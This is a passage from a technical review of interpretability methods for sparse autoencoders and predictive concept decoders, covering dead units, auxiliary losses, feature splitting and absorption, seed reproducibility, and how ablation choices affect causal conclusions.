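AuxK does not transfer easily to a predictive concept decoder, which has no reconstruction error to work with. To find out what the dead concepts could add, the experimenter would have to run the decoder a second time. Huang and colleagues did not try this, because it would have doubled the number of forward and backward passes through the decoder. They used a simpler loss that involves only the encoder:

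L_aux = −(ε/k_aux) Σ eᵢ · x,

where eᵢ is the encoder row of concept i. The sum covers the k_aux inactive concepts whose rows have the largest dot product with x. They set k_aux to 500 and ε to 0.0001, and report that training was not very sensitive to either value.

The gradient of this loss with respect to eᵢ is −(ε/k_aux)x, so each update adds a small multiple of the activation vector x to the row eᵢ. This raises the concept's score on x and on similar inputs. In the five-unit example, if such updates added a total of 0.12x to unit 3's row, the row would change from (0, 0, 1) to (0.36, 0.24, 1.06). Unit 3's score would rise from 0.5 to 2.09, just above unit 2's score of 2.0, and it would enter the code. From then on, the main loss would train it as well.

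Unlike AuxK, this loss can reach a concept with a negative score, if it is among the 500 closest to becoming active. It also pushes concepts towards selection whether or not they would add anything, because it moves them towards the whole activation vector, including the parts that live concepts already represent. In the example, unit 3 gets selected by moving towards the directions of units 1 and 2. The auxiliary loss doesn't separate them, though the main loss may do so later.

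Over 72 million tokens, the auxiliary loss kept over 90% of the concepts active, leaving fewer than 3,300 dead. Without it, nearly a third had died, or roughly 10,000.

Neither annealing k nor giving all encoder rows the same length helped. In annealing, k starts at 4,096, the dimension of the activation vector, and falls to its final value over the first 10% of training. Annealing had worked for SAEs in earlier research. It gives every unit an easier start, so it may not suit a dictionary whose concepts become inactive gradually over the rest of training.

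### Changing the activations or the starting bias

Mean-centering removes the constant shift that leaves many units dead before training begins. The experimenter initializes the bias b to the average activation vector μ, so the dictionary does not have to learn it. This adds no computation when the dictionary is in use, because the standard design already subtracts b. Simon and colleagues use the geometric median by default instead of the mean, because it works better on some models.

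Without any auxiliary loss, mean-centering cut the share of units that were dead at initialization from 83% to nearly zero on ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. It changed little on GPT-2 and Pythia, where γ is low. Mean-centering also made the results less sensitive to the learning rate. Simon and colleagues cite a related technique from Conerly and colleagues (2025), which sets each unit's encoder bias so that the unit fires at a chosen rate from the start. This compensates for the mean without measuring it separately.

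Mean-centering cannot help when the activations vary in only a few directions. PCA whitening addresses this by rescaling the activations to have equal variance in every principal direction. It left no dead units on Evo1 or in any other layer where Simon and colleagues found this problem. But whitening also changes what the dictionary learns to reconstruct, because the loss now penalizes errors in directions that barely varied in the original activations as much as errors in directions that varied a lot, even if the former contain mostly noise.

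### Changing who competes with whom

Other methods change how units get places in the code. BatchTopK, for example, selects the highest scores across a whole batch, so inputs share their places. Suppose a batch contains two inputs and k = 2, so there are four places. The highest scores are 3.0, 2.0 and 1.6 on the first input, and 0.9 and 0.4 on the second. Plain top-k selection takes two from each. BatchTopK takes 3.0, 2.0, 1.6 and 0.9, so the third-ranked unit on the first input gets a place and a gradient. However, the unit that scored 0.4 loses its place, so a unit that only ever has low scores may be selected less often than under plain top-k.

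Feature Choice, which Kola Ayonrinde proposed in 2024, activates each unit on the inputs in the batch where it scores highest, rather than activating the highest-scoring units for each input. The experimenter sets how many inputs each unit gets, so every unit is used in training. This doesn't guarantee that every unit is meaningful, because a unit with a meaningless direction also has inputs on which it scores highest.

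A third approach, Matching Pursuit, selects units one at a time. Each step picks the unit that best matches what is left of the activation vector and then subtracts that unit's contribution. In the five-unit example with k = 3, plain top-k selection would pick units 1, 2 and 4. Matching Pursuit would first pick units 1 and 2, which leaves (0, 0, 0.5), and then unit 3 rather than unit 4, because most of unit 4's score came from its overlap with unit 2. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found no dead units in their Matching Pursuit dictionaries at any setting.

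An experimenter can also remove the units that are repeatedly selected in the top k. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 65,536 units on the activations of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Their plain top-k dictionary had 52,965 dead units, leaving 12,571 alive. They then kept about 30,000 of the 65,536 units, chosen for interpretability and steerability, and added about 2,000 new units for named concepts. The combined dictionary had no dead units.

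If both counts are correct, at least 17,000 of the units that Kulkarni and colleagues kept had previously been dead. The units' weights stayed frozen, so they did not recover by learning better directions. Kulkarni and colleagues attribute the recovery to removing units that fired frequently. This would mean that many of the dead units had been outranked by the frequent ones and began to fire once those were gone.

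### Conflicting results for Matryoshka dictionaries

Kulkarni and colleagues compared three ways of training a dictionary on the same CLIP activations. They measured interpretability by how closely a unit's activity across many images matched a text concept. They measured steerability by setting one unit to a high value and all others to zero, then checking whether a vision-language model named that unit's concept.

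| Training method | Dead units | Live units | Mean interpretability | Mean steerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 52,965 | 12,571 | 0.162 | 0.228 |
| BatchTopK | 56,899 | 8,637 | 0.158 | 0.226 |
| Matryoshka | 4 | 65,532 | 0.154 | 0.198 |

BatchTopK had slightly more dead units than plain top-k, so selecting active units across a batch did not prevent units from dying here. The Matryoshka dictionary, which also used batch-level selection, had almost none. On artificial data, however, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka dictionaries had more dead units than BatchTopK ones when k was low (about 15 active units per sample).

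Part of the explanation may be how AuxK interacts with nesting. The first 128 units, which form the smallest of the nested dictionaries, leave a large residual, while the full dictionary leaves a small one. Standard AuxK trains every dead unit on the small residual, which is the wrong target for a dead unit in the first block. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore gave each block its own auxiliary loss,

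L_aux,j = sⱼ‖Dⱼz_aux,j − (x − x̂ⱼ)‖²,

where x̂ⱼ is the reconstruction from all units up to the end of block j, and Dⱼz_aux,j is what the dead units within that block can contribute. The factor sⱼ reduces the loss when few units in the block are dead. This lowered the number of dead units and improved the dictionary, especially at low k, but did not eliminate the problem.

That explains why nesting can cause units to die, but not why the Matryoshka dictionary on CLIP had only four dead units. Kulkarni and colleagues say that Matryoshka dictionaries were designed to overcome dead units, but Bussmann and colleagues designed the nesting to separate general concepts from specific ones. The CLIP comparison also omits the values of k, the auxiliary losses and the counting window. If k was well above the level at which the artificial dictionaries had problems, the two results would not conflict.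 A long counting window would also help reconcile them, since units that fire very rarely would count as alive.

Neither point explains the gap between 4 and 52,965 within the CLIP experiment. All three dictionaries used the same activations, so the cause must be a difference in training, and nesting may not have been the only one. The result shows that some Matryoshka training recipe keeps nearly every unit active on CLIP, but not that nesting itself prevents dead units.

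### Whether revived units are useful

An active unit is useful only if it represents something the other units miss. The strongest positive evidence comes from ESM3, where a mean-centered dictionary detected more biological concepts than a standard one four times larger. Simon and colleagues also found about twice as many units whose strongest inputs scored above 0.5 for similarity to one another.

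The comparison has some limits. Simon and colleagues tested only the 187 of 833 listed concepts that a dictionary for a related protein model had already detected at least moderately well, so the results provide little evidence about harder concepts. The gains also shrank as the dictionary grew. Going from 2,048 to 8,192 mean-centered units added only 27 concepts. The extra units may represent things that are not on the list, or they may repeat what others already represent. Because mean-centering prevents deaths at the start, the test compares dictionaries with many and few live units rather than tracking units that died and were revived.

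The predictive concept decoder is closer to a test of revival, because its auxiliary loss acts on concepts that have stopped firing. With this loss, the average interpretability score and the coverage of user attributes both kept improving with more data, though the gains began to level off beyond 100 million tokens. Coverage is again the more informative measure, because fewer dead concepts could by itself raise the average. Huang and colleagues did not score the revived concepts separately, so the concepts that became better detectors could still be ones that never died, since having more active concepts may allow the others to specialise.

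A dictionary with fewer dead units does not always have better units. Simon and colleagues normalised each ESM3 activation vector instead of centering it. This lowered the share of dead units from about 75% to about 20%, but the dictionary detected fewer biological concepts than the standard one. Matching Pursuit dictionaries had no dead units and the best reconstruction of any design that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested, but they recovered the true features poorly. Small overlaps between feature directions let them reduce the error without learning the features themselves.

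The results for the CLIP dictionaries are consistent with this. The Matryoshka version had the most live units and the lowest average scores, although the averages are hard to compare because it is unclear whether they include dead units. If they do not, the Matryoshka average covers about five times as many units as the top-k average.

The dictionary's coverage of concepts was also uneven. Kulkarni and colleagues found a matching unit for 96% of the 1,197 visual concepts in one standard set. For two larger sets of concepts related to ImageNet, the photo collection used in training, the figures were 73% and 55%. Even with 65,532 live units, the dictionary had no matching unit for many of the concepts a user might look for.

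Kulkarni and colleagues also describe 23,763 units in this dictionary, or 36%, as largely inactive, because they scored below average on both interpretability and steerability. Nearly all of these units do fire at least sometimes, since the paper counted only four dead units. Zeroing one of the largely inactive units raised the reconstruction error about 11 times as much, on average, as zeroing a unit that was interpretable but hard to steer. A unit can therefore help to rebuild the activation vector without representing anything a person could name.

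A revived unit may also duplicate one that is already active. It would then count as active and could score well for interpretability, but it would add little to the dictionary. On artificial data, an experimenter can check for this by matching each unit to its closest true feature and counting how many different features are matched. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso include this measure, which they call uniqueness, in their benchmark. For real activations, the true features are unknown, so the experimenter has to compare the units with one another.

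## How one signal comes to occupy several units

A dictionary can have thousands of dead units and still hold duplicates among the live ones, because the training loss includes no comparison between units. In a top-k SAE or a PCD, the main loss depends only on the vector that the units produce together, so it is the same whether one unit or two produce that vector. A dead unit could represent something new, but it receives no gradient.

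Top-k selection discourages only duplicates that fire together. Suppose k is 3 in the five-unit example and unit 4 is an exact copy of unit 2. Both score 2.0 and enter the code, so the reconstruction becomes (3, 4, 0), with a squared error of 4.25. Halving the two values would remove most of this error, and merging the units would bring it to zero by freeing a place for unit 3. But if the copies fire on different inputs, each input uses one place and the reconstruction is exactly what one unit would give, so training does not favor merging them.

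Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, make a similar argument about dictionaries with a sparsity penalty. Units with the same encoder row always fire together, so merging them lowers the penalty. Units with the same decoder direction but different encoder rows can avoid the penalty by firing at different times, which Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. They suggest that penalising dead units may favour sharding, because sharding keeps more units active. If so, some units that an auxiliary loss revives may be shards of concepts the dictionary already had.

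### Four ways to carry one signal

Shards are the clearest case of near-parallel units, which write in almost the same direction. Zhang and Wang describe two units in a top-k dictionary of about 65,000 units trained on Pythia-160M. One fires on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times in the sample, but only 7 times together. Their encoder rows had a cosine similarity of 0.21 and their decoder directions 0.74 (1 is parallel, 0 is at right angles). Zhang and Wang then added each decoder direction, at equal strength, to activations where neither unit was active. The score of one chosen next token rose by an average of 0.56 with one direction and 0.61 with the other. This example covers one pair on 18 prompts, so it doesn't show how common sharding is.

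A broad concept can also split into narrower ones. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied units that respond to a token's first letter in published dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B. In one dictionary, one unit fired on tokens starting with lowercase "l" and another on tokens starting with capital "L". To find such splits, they trained a classifier for each letter on the best single unit, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a split when adding a unit raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. Adding a second unit clearly raised the score for L but hardly changed it for N.

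Absorption is harder to notice. In a dictionary with about 16,000 units, Chanin and colleagues found one that detects tokens starting with "S" with an F1 score of 0.81. It does not fire on "short", although the model can identify the word's first letter. A unit for the word "short" fires instead. That unit's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 to the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main unit's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the "starts with S" signal. Ablating it affected the model's answer about the first letter far more than ablating any other unit did. The effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from the unit's direction.

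Some signals have no unit of their own. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a dictionary with three units for colours and three for shapes, which represents a blue square by activating "blue" and "square" together. Neither unit alone identifies blue squares, since "blue" also fires on blue circles. The signal therefore occupies two units, which are not redundant because neither can replace the other.

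In practice, units may combine features less neatly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained dictionaries of 4,096 units on artificial data with four times as many features, and they expect units in such narrow dictionaries to encode mixtures of features. Single units did not fully isolate the information in the activation vector. The best design detected true features with an average F1 score of about 0.88 per unit, while linear classifiers that used the whole vector reached 0.97, though only on the 4,096 most common features.

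### Why absorption pays

The representation of "short" can be split into p, the "starts with S" direction, and q, everything else that distinguishes the word. An ideal dictionary represents the word as p + q, using two active units. If the "short" unit learns the direction p + q, it can represent the word by itself, and the "starts with S" unit can stay off without changing the reconstruction. Under a sparsity penalty, this lowers the loss directly. Under top-k selection, it frees a place for another unit.

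Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features at right angles and a dictionary of four units trained with a sparsity penalty. When the features occurred independently, each unit learned one of them. They then made feature 1 occur only when feature 0 did, just as "short" occurs only where "starts with S" applies. The unit for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the unit for feature 1 learned the sum of both directions. The other two units still learned their features perfectly. A unit for a general feature can therefore fail to fire in some cases where that feature is present, even when the data fit the dictionary's assumptions exactly.

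To count absorption in real dictionaries, the researchers looked for tokens where a linear classifier identified the first letter but every unit for that letter was inactive. They then ablated the active units. They counted a token as a case of absorption if ablating one unit had a much larger effect than ablating any other, and that unit's direction overlapped at least slightly with the classifier's. This test misses cases where several units absorb the signal together or the main unit fires weakly, so they consider the count an underestimate. The test also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention has moved the information to another token. They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including top-k ones for Llama 3.2 1B.

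### What a wider dictionary adds

A larger dictionary for Leask and colleagues' example could have nine units, one for each combination of colour and shape. Suppose the colour and shape directions have length one and are at right angles. With k = 1, the six-unit dictionary can represent either the colour or the shape, which leaves a squared error of 1, while the nine-unit dictionary has no error. With k = 2, neither dictionary has any error, so the loss is the same for both. A small k therefore favours units for combinations, provided the dictionary is wide enough to include them.

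Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in a dictionary of 49,152 units trained on GPT-2 Small. They trained a second dictionary on the decoder directions of the first, which rebuilt each direction from an average of about four of its 2,304 components. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into components for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a unit's components, GPT-4o-mini picked the right unit from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. However, the components explained only 55% of the variance in the directions.

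Wider dictionaries also add new concepts. Leask and colleagues inserted units from a dictionary of 1,536 into one of 768, one at a time. Units with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every unit in the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstruction. More similar units tended to make it worse, because the dictionary then represented the same thing twice. By this cutoff, 657 of the 1,536 units were new, including one for "make sure". The other 879 each resembled at least one of the 768 smaller-dictionary units, so at least one of those 768 had several counterparts. These dictionaries used a sparsity penalty, so the proportions could differ under top-k selection.

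Chanin and colleagues found more splitting when fewer units were active per input, and more absorption when dictionaries were wider or had fewer active units. However, raising k has a drawback. On artificial data, units in dictionaries with a higher k detected more occurrences of their features but also fired more often when those features were absent.

### A larger k and rare units

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) is by Huang, Jiang and colleagues, a separate group from the developers of predictive concept decoders. They measured each unit's sensitivity, which is the probability that a unit that fires on a text also fires on a paraphrase of it. They trained top-k dictionaries on layer 8 of GPT-2 with three widths and three values of k, using three seeds for each combination.

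The table gives averages for rare units, which are active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs. It leaves out units that fired less often because there was too little data on them. An input is near the cutoff if its last selected score and its first rejected one differ by less than 0.01.

| k | Sensitivity of rare units | Inputs near the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

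Width made little difference on average, with sensitivities of 0.575, 0.589 and 0.570 from the narrowest dictionary to the widest. Reconstruction improved as k rose, so choosing k by reconstruction error alone would mean picking the setting with the least reliable rare units.

With a large k, the last places go to units with nearly equal scores, and a small change in wording can reorder them. Of the active units closest to the cutoff, 94% dropped out on the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. One unit fell from rank 128, the last active place, to rank 155 on a paraphrase. If the unit that replaces it writes a similar direction, the signal has only moved to another unit, as it did when unit 4 displaced unit 2 in the five-unit example. Huang, Jiang and colleagues leave open whether such dropouts mean that the code has lost the concept.

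The drop in sensitivity may overstate the problem. Some units respond to particular words, and a paraphrase should switch those off. The researchers also measured sensitivity on the average of a text's token vectors, although the dictionaries had learned to reconstruct single tokens. Width may also matter more than the averages for each width suggest. In a five-seed comparison, dictionaries with 12,288 units and k = 128 scored 0.585, above the 0.497 average for that k. This suggests that narrower dictionaries lost more.

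One attempted repair adds a loss term to keep the units active on a text ranked above their closest competitors on its paraphrase. On GPT-2, this raised the sensitivity of rare units on new texts from 0.467 to 0.555, with almost no change in reconstruction. It did not help on Gemma-2-9B.

### What each measure of redundancy misses

The most common measure of redundancy is the similarity of decoder directions. Zhang and Wang applied it to more than 600 dictionaries, counting two units as redundant if their cosine similarity was above 0.7. They also ranked units by dominance, a unit's average share of the total activation on an input. In the median dictionary, units in the most dominant quarter averaged 1.64 times as many redundant partners as active units overall. They had more partners than the overall average in about 72% of dictionaries. Duplicates are therefore most common among the units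 likely to appear near the top of a concept list. Dominance measures a unit's share of the code, not its effect on the subject model.

A similarity of 0.7 is far above chance, since the similarity between two random directions in 768 dimensions rarely exceeds 0.1. But about half of each direction's squared length is still in the component orthogonal to the other, so each unit can contribute a good deal that its partner does not.

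Pairwise similarity can also miss units that add nothing. A unit for "blue square", built by adding the two directions, has a similarity of 0.71 to each of them and counts as a duplicate of both. A unit for "large blue square", built the same way from three directions, has a similarity of only 0.58 to each, so it counts as distinct even though its three parts could replace it completely. Similarity also ignores how strongly a unit fires, so it would do little to show that the "short" unit carries the "starts with S" signal.

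Co-activation, or how often two units fire together, misses shards, split concepts and absorption, because in all of these the units mostly fire on different inputs. It can also flag distinct concepts that tend to occur together. Leask and colleagues found that units with similar decoder directions usually had similar activity (an R² of 0.87 for cosine similarities above 0.5), but they compared units from two separate dictionaries, so the units did not compete with each other for places. Within single dictionaries, Zhang and Wang found that 21.5% of pairs with similar decoder directions fired at largely separate positions. In another 15.3%, one unit fired largely within the positions where the other fired.

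An experimenter can instead test how well a combination of other units' decoder directions reproduces a unit's own. This test is useful only if the combination is limited to a few units. GPT-2 Small's activation vectors have 768 numbers, so any 768 independent decoder directions can reproduce every other direction exactly. Without a limit, practically every unit in a dictionary of 49,152 would count as redundant. Leask and colleagues' second dictionary imposes such a limit, but its results depend on how many components it has and how many each unit may use. Predicting when a unit fires is a different test. Other units may predict this perfectly but be unable to replace the unit because none of them writes the same direction.

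Even on artificial data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's uniqueness score does not measure how closely each unit matches a true feature. It counts even a unit that resembles no true feature as tracking whichever one is nearest.

### Different seeds, different units

If each concept had one natural unit, retraining a dictionary should produce the same units. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with top-k dictionaries that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. They paired the units of two dictionaries one to one to maximize average similarity, once using encoder rows and once decoder directions. They counted a unit as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

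Dictionaries trained from different seeds shared 42% of their units on Pythia 160M, with 32,768 units, and 30% on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 units. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries on Pythia, about 35% of the units in each had no match in any of the other eight. Overlap shrank as width or k increased and grew with longer training. Top-k dictionaries overlapped less than ReLU ones, even at similar sparsity.

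Unshared units were harder to interpret on average, but some had accurate descriptions. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its assigned partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10. The other dictionary may lack this concept or spread it over several units. The matching doesn't show which, because it allows each unit only one partner.

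More data makes the units more reproducible, though slowly. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared BatchTopK dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2% of units matched. With 50 million, 29% did. The paper also proves that the units converge as data grows, if training finds the best solution and that solution is unique apart from the order of its units. In the colour and shape example, the best solution is not unique at k = 2, because separate units and combined ones both give zero error, so more data would not determine which of them a dictionary learns.

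Ghosh and colleagues also cite earlier work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that seed-dependent units contribute little to reconstruction and cluster in small regions of activation space that reappear across seeds. On this reading, two dictionaries may find the same plane but divide it along different directions, so a signal can occupy one unit in one dictionary and several in the other. Measuring how similar the directions are does not show whether ablations have the same effect in both dictionaries.

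### When a finer unit is a separate concept

Whether two units count as duplicates depends on the level of detail. Chanin and colleagues do not consider splitting a problem in itself, since some users want one unit for "starts with L" and others want separate units for upper and lower case. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones), and they conclude that no single dictionary size provides such a set. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing whichever suits the task. Zhang and Wang treat redundancy as a defect, but they too define a dictionary's quality relative to a set of concepts at a chosen level of detail.

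Whether the units for "the" and possessives represent one concept or two depends on what is being studied. In a study of determiners, the class of words that includes both "the" and "whose", they are two units for one concept, but merging them would hide whether the model separates definiteness from possession. The units have similar effects on one next token, which supports treating them as one concept, but tests on other tokens might reveal a difference.

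Under absorption, the "starts with S" unit detects words that start with S, except for "short" and any other words whose own units carry the signal instead. This is not a natural concept at any level of detail, and the exceptions depend on which other units the dictionary contains. A user who doesn't see "starts with S" in the list of active units for "short" could wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the word's first letter.

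## What happens when one unit is removed

Similar directions or firing patterns suggest that one unit could replace another, but only an intervention such as ablation can show whether it does. Two ablations of the same unit can give different results because they may intervene at different points, replace its activation with different values or measure different outputs.

### From the cut to the measurement

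Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, ablated units that respond to a single word, which makes it clear what output each unit should affect. Their procedure has five steps:

1. They ran 4,096 passages of 128 tokens through the model and found the positions where the unit was active. They skipped units with fewer than five such positions.
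2. At an active position, they subtracted the unit's contribution from the activation vector: x′ = x − f·w_dec, where f is the unit's value and w_dec is its decoder direction.
3. They ran the later layers on x′.
4. They recorded the change in the logit of the unit's word. A logit is the score that a model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities.
5. They averaged this change over the active positions and compared it with the effect of removing matched controls, which were random other units of similar average strength (within a factor of two).

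Subtracting the unit from x leaves the reconstruction error in place. Deleting the unit from the code and passing the decoder's output to the later layers removes the error too. In the five-unit example, where x is (3, 2, 0.5), subtracting unit 2 gives (3, 0, 0.5), and deleting it from the code gives (3, 0, 0). To isolate the effect of unit 2 with the second method, the experimenter has to compare the result with a run on the full reconstruction, (3, 2, 0), rather than on x. Otherwise, any damage from dropping the error counts as an effect of the unit.

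The measured effect of an ablation also depends on which output is measured. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 12 and the runner-up has 9. An ablation that lowers the first to 10 clearly changes the logit, but the token still ranks first, so the model's answer and accuracy stay the same. If the ablation lowers every logit by 2, the probabilities do not change. The difference between two logits is therefore more informative than one logit alone.

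Cho and colleagues also measured what they call recovery by applying the model's final output step to the activation vector immediately after the cut and checking whether the word's rank stayed within about twice its original value. They interpret high recovery as a sign that other units compensate. But this measurement is taken before any later layer runs, so it cannot capture any response by those layers to the cut. Removing the control units also left the word's rank within this range at least 99.96% of the time. High recovery can therefore mean either that other units carry the same signal or that the removed unit contributed little to the word's score.

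### What takes the unit's place

An experimenter can replace a unit's value in several ways:

- Zero ablation sets it to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over a reference dataset.
- Resample ablation uses its value on another, randomly chosen input.
- Counterfactual ablation uses its value on a matched input that differs only in the detail under study.
- Optimal ablation uses the constant that damages the output least.

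Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed the last method because a replacement value can do damage in two ways. It deletes information about the input, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure. It can also insert false information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. The network may then treat the input as a different one, or receive a combination of values that never occurred in training.

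Write M(x) for the model's normal output and M(x, a) for its output when the component has the value a. Optimal ablation chooses

a* = argmin E[L(M(x, a), M(x))],

the constant that minimises the average loss L between the two outputs. No constant carries information about the particular input, so every constant deletes the same information. If zero does more damage than a*, the extra damage must come from spoofing. Resampling cannot do better than a* either, because its expected loss is an average over the losses of many constants. In practice, the experimenter has to search for a*. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark of interpretability methods, describes a search that starts from the mean and improves it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps.

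Li and Janson compared the methods by ablating attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention layer) and MLPs in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. By their argument, about 89% of the damage from zeroing a typical component came from spoofing.

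*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives a similar explanation of why zero ablation is harsh. All components share the residual stream, so zeroing an irrelevant one can still give later components inputs unlike any they normally receive. The researchers had to keep more components to preserve the model's performance when they used zero ablation.

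These results concern attention heads and MLPs, whose outputs are rarely zero. Because a dictionary unit is zero on most inputs, Mueller considers zero ablation reasonable for sparse dictionaries but generally not elsewhere (*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, 2024). If a unit fires on 1% of inputs with a value of 4, its mean is 0.04, so replacing it with its mean is almost the same as setting it to zero, and a value resampled from another input is zero 99% of the time. But if a unit fires on every input with values between 8 and 12, zero is far outside its normal range.

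Zero can also be a normal value for a unit but abnormal given the rest of the code. Removing the "blue" unit from the code for a blue square leaves a square with no colour, which the network may never have processed. In a PCD, deleting a concept from the finished code leaves a token with fifteen concepts, but the decoder always received sixteen in training. Huang and colleagues increased this number in tests on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers. With 32 concepts, the decoder identified the harmful request more often, but using 64 could make it less accurate, which they attribute to inputs too far from those in training.

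Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, identify a further problem, which is that the same replacement can have opposite effects on different inputs. They studied neurons that help a model judge whether a statement is true, using pairs of statements that differ in one detail. If a neuron has one value on the original statement and another on its partner, let m be the midpoint between them and Δ the partner's value minus the original. Replacing the neuron's value with v then gives a dose of

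λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron at its original value, 0 sets it to the midpoint between that value and its partner's, and −1 sets it to the partner's value. Suppose the neuron's value is 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner. Zeroing it on the true statement is a dose of −4, which pushes the neuron far past its value for "false". Zeroing it on the false statement is a dose of +4, which also pushes it further towards "false", the correct answer in this case. Ablation would therefore tend to make the model's answer worse on the true statement and better on the false one, and an average over both could hide the neuron's role.

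### Where the cut falls

As the five-unit example showed, the result can depend on whether the unit is removed before or after top-k selection. Suppose that units A, B and C carry the same signal, with pre-activations of 4.0, 3.8 and 3.7, and that an unrelated unit, D, has a pre-activation of 1.0. With k = 2, the code contains A and B. The system answers yes if the selected values among A, B and C sum to more than 3.5.

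| Intervention | Code | Sum for the signal | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A 4.0, B 3.8 | 7.8 | Yes |
| Zero A after selection | B 3.8 | 3.8 | Yes |
| Mask A before selection | B 3.8, C 3.7 | 7.5 | Yes |
| Zero A and B after selection | Empty | 0 | No |
| Mask A and B before selection | C 3.7, D 1.0 | 3.7 | Yes |

Removing A before or after selection leaves the answer at yes, but for different reasons. When the experimenter zeroes A after selection, nothing replaces it, but B alone is enough for a yes. When they mask A before selection, C takes its place and almost restores the sum. Removing both A and B after selection eliminates the signal and changes the answer. If they remove both before selection, C is still selected, and its 3.7 is enough for a yes.

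The experimenter can also subtract A's contribution from the activation vector and then run the encoder again. Suppose the encoder rows of B and C each have a dot product of 0.9 with A's decoder direction. Subtracting 4.0 times that direction lowers both scores by 3.6, to 0.2 and 0.1. If A's own score falls to zero and D's does not change, the new code contains D and B, the signal's sum is 0.2 and the answer is no. The subtraction also removes most of what B and C were detecting, so the changed answer does not show that A was necessary.

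Whether to mask a unit before or after top-k selection depends on the question. The top-k step is part of a PCD, so masking a concept before selection shows what the decoder would answer if the concept were missing and everything else ran as usual. But a subject model has no top-k step. If an experimenter masks an SAE unit before selection and another unit restores the reconstruction, the result shows that the dictionary can represent the signal in another way, but not whether the subject model uses it.

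### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers have long discussed cases where removing a cause leaves its effect unchanged. Under David Lewis's influential 1973 test of causal dependence, an event depends on a cause if it happens when the cause is present and would not have happened without it. Mueller argues that most causal methods in interpretability rely on this test and inherit its problems with redundant causes.

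One problem is overdetermination. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so the breaking does not depend on either throw, and the test finds no cause. Units A and B overdetermine the answer in the same way when both are in the code, because 4.0 and 3.8 each exceed 3.5.

The other problem is preemption. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if Suzy had not thrown. Unit C is like Billy's rock, because it has no effect while A and B occupy both places but takes over when either is removed. Mueller says that a simple ablation would find the first cause and miss the backup. That is true only if the backup is weaker than the original. If the backup takes over completely, removing the first cause changes nothing and the experimenter misses both.

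A yes-or-no answer makes these problems worse because it can hide a partial effect. Zeroing A after selection cuts the signal's sum from 7.8 to 3.8, which an experimenter who measured the sum would notice. Mueller points out that causes in neural networks usually add up, so each one has some measurable effect, and that as of 2024 nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model.

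But a continuous output does not always show the effect, because later components can saturate. Suppose a component responds to the sum s with strength 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which levels off at 1. Reducing s from 7.8 to 3.8 removes about half the signal but lowers the response by only about 2%, from 0.9996 to 0.978.

Mueller recommends adding a unit where it is absent as well as removing it where it is present. In the example, adding A, B or C alone to a code without the signal changes the answer from no to yes. This identifies all three units, including the backup that single ablations missed. However, it shows only that each unit is sufficient, not that the system normally needs it.

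The effects of an ablation may also not reach the output. Mueller illustrates this with a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards them, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because they ducked, but they did not survive because of the boulder. Likewise, one unit can affect a later unit, and that later unit can affect the output, even though the first unit does not.

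Such a unit can still help explain the computation. An earlier analysis of Pythia-70M identified a unit in layer 3 that helps the model continue number sequences, but did not show what activated it. Mueller measured effects on that unit instead of on the final output, and found earlier units that detect individual numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences.

### Signal that survives the cut

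Even if no other unit takes over, the signal can remain in the reconstruction error, as the 0.5 did in the five-unit example. A unit can also capture only part of a signal. Suppose the signal has a strength of 5 and the unit writes 4 of it. Subtracting the unit's contribution leaves 1 in the activation vector, and if later layers respond to anything above 0.8, the output may not change.

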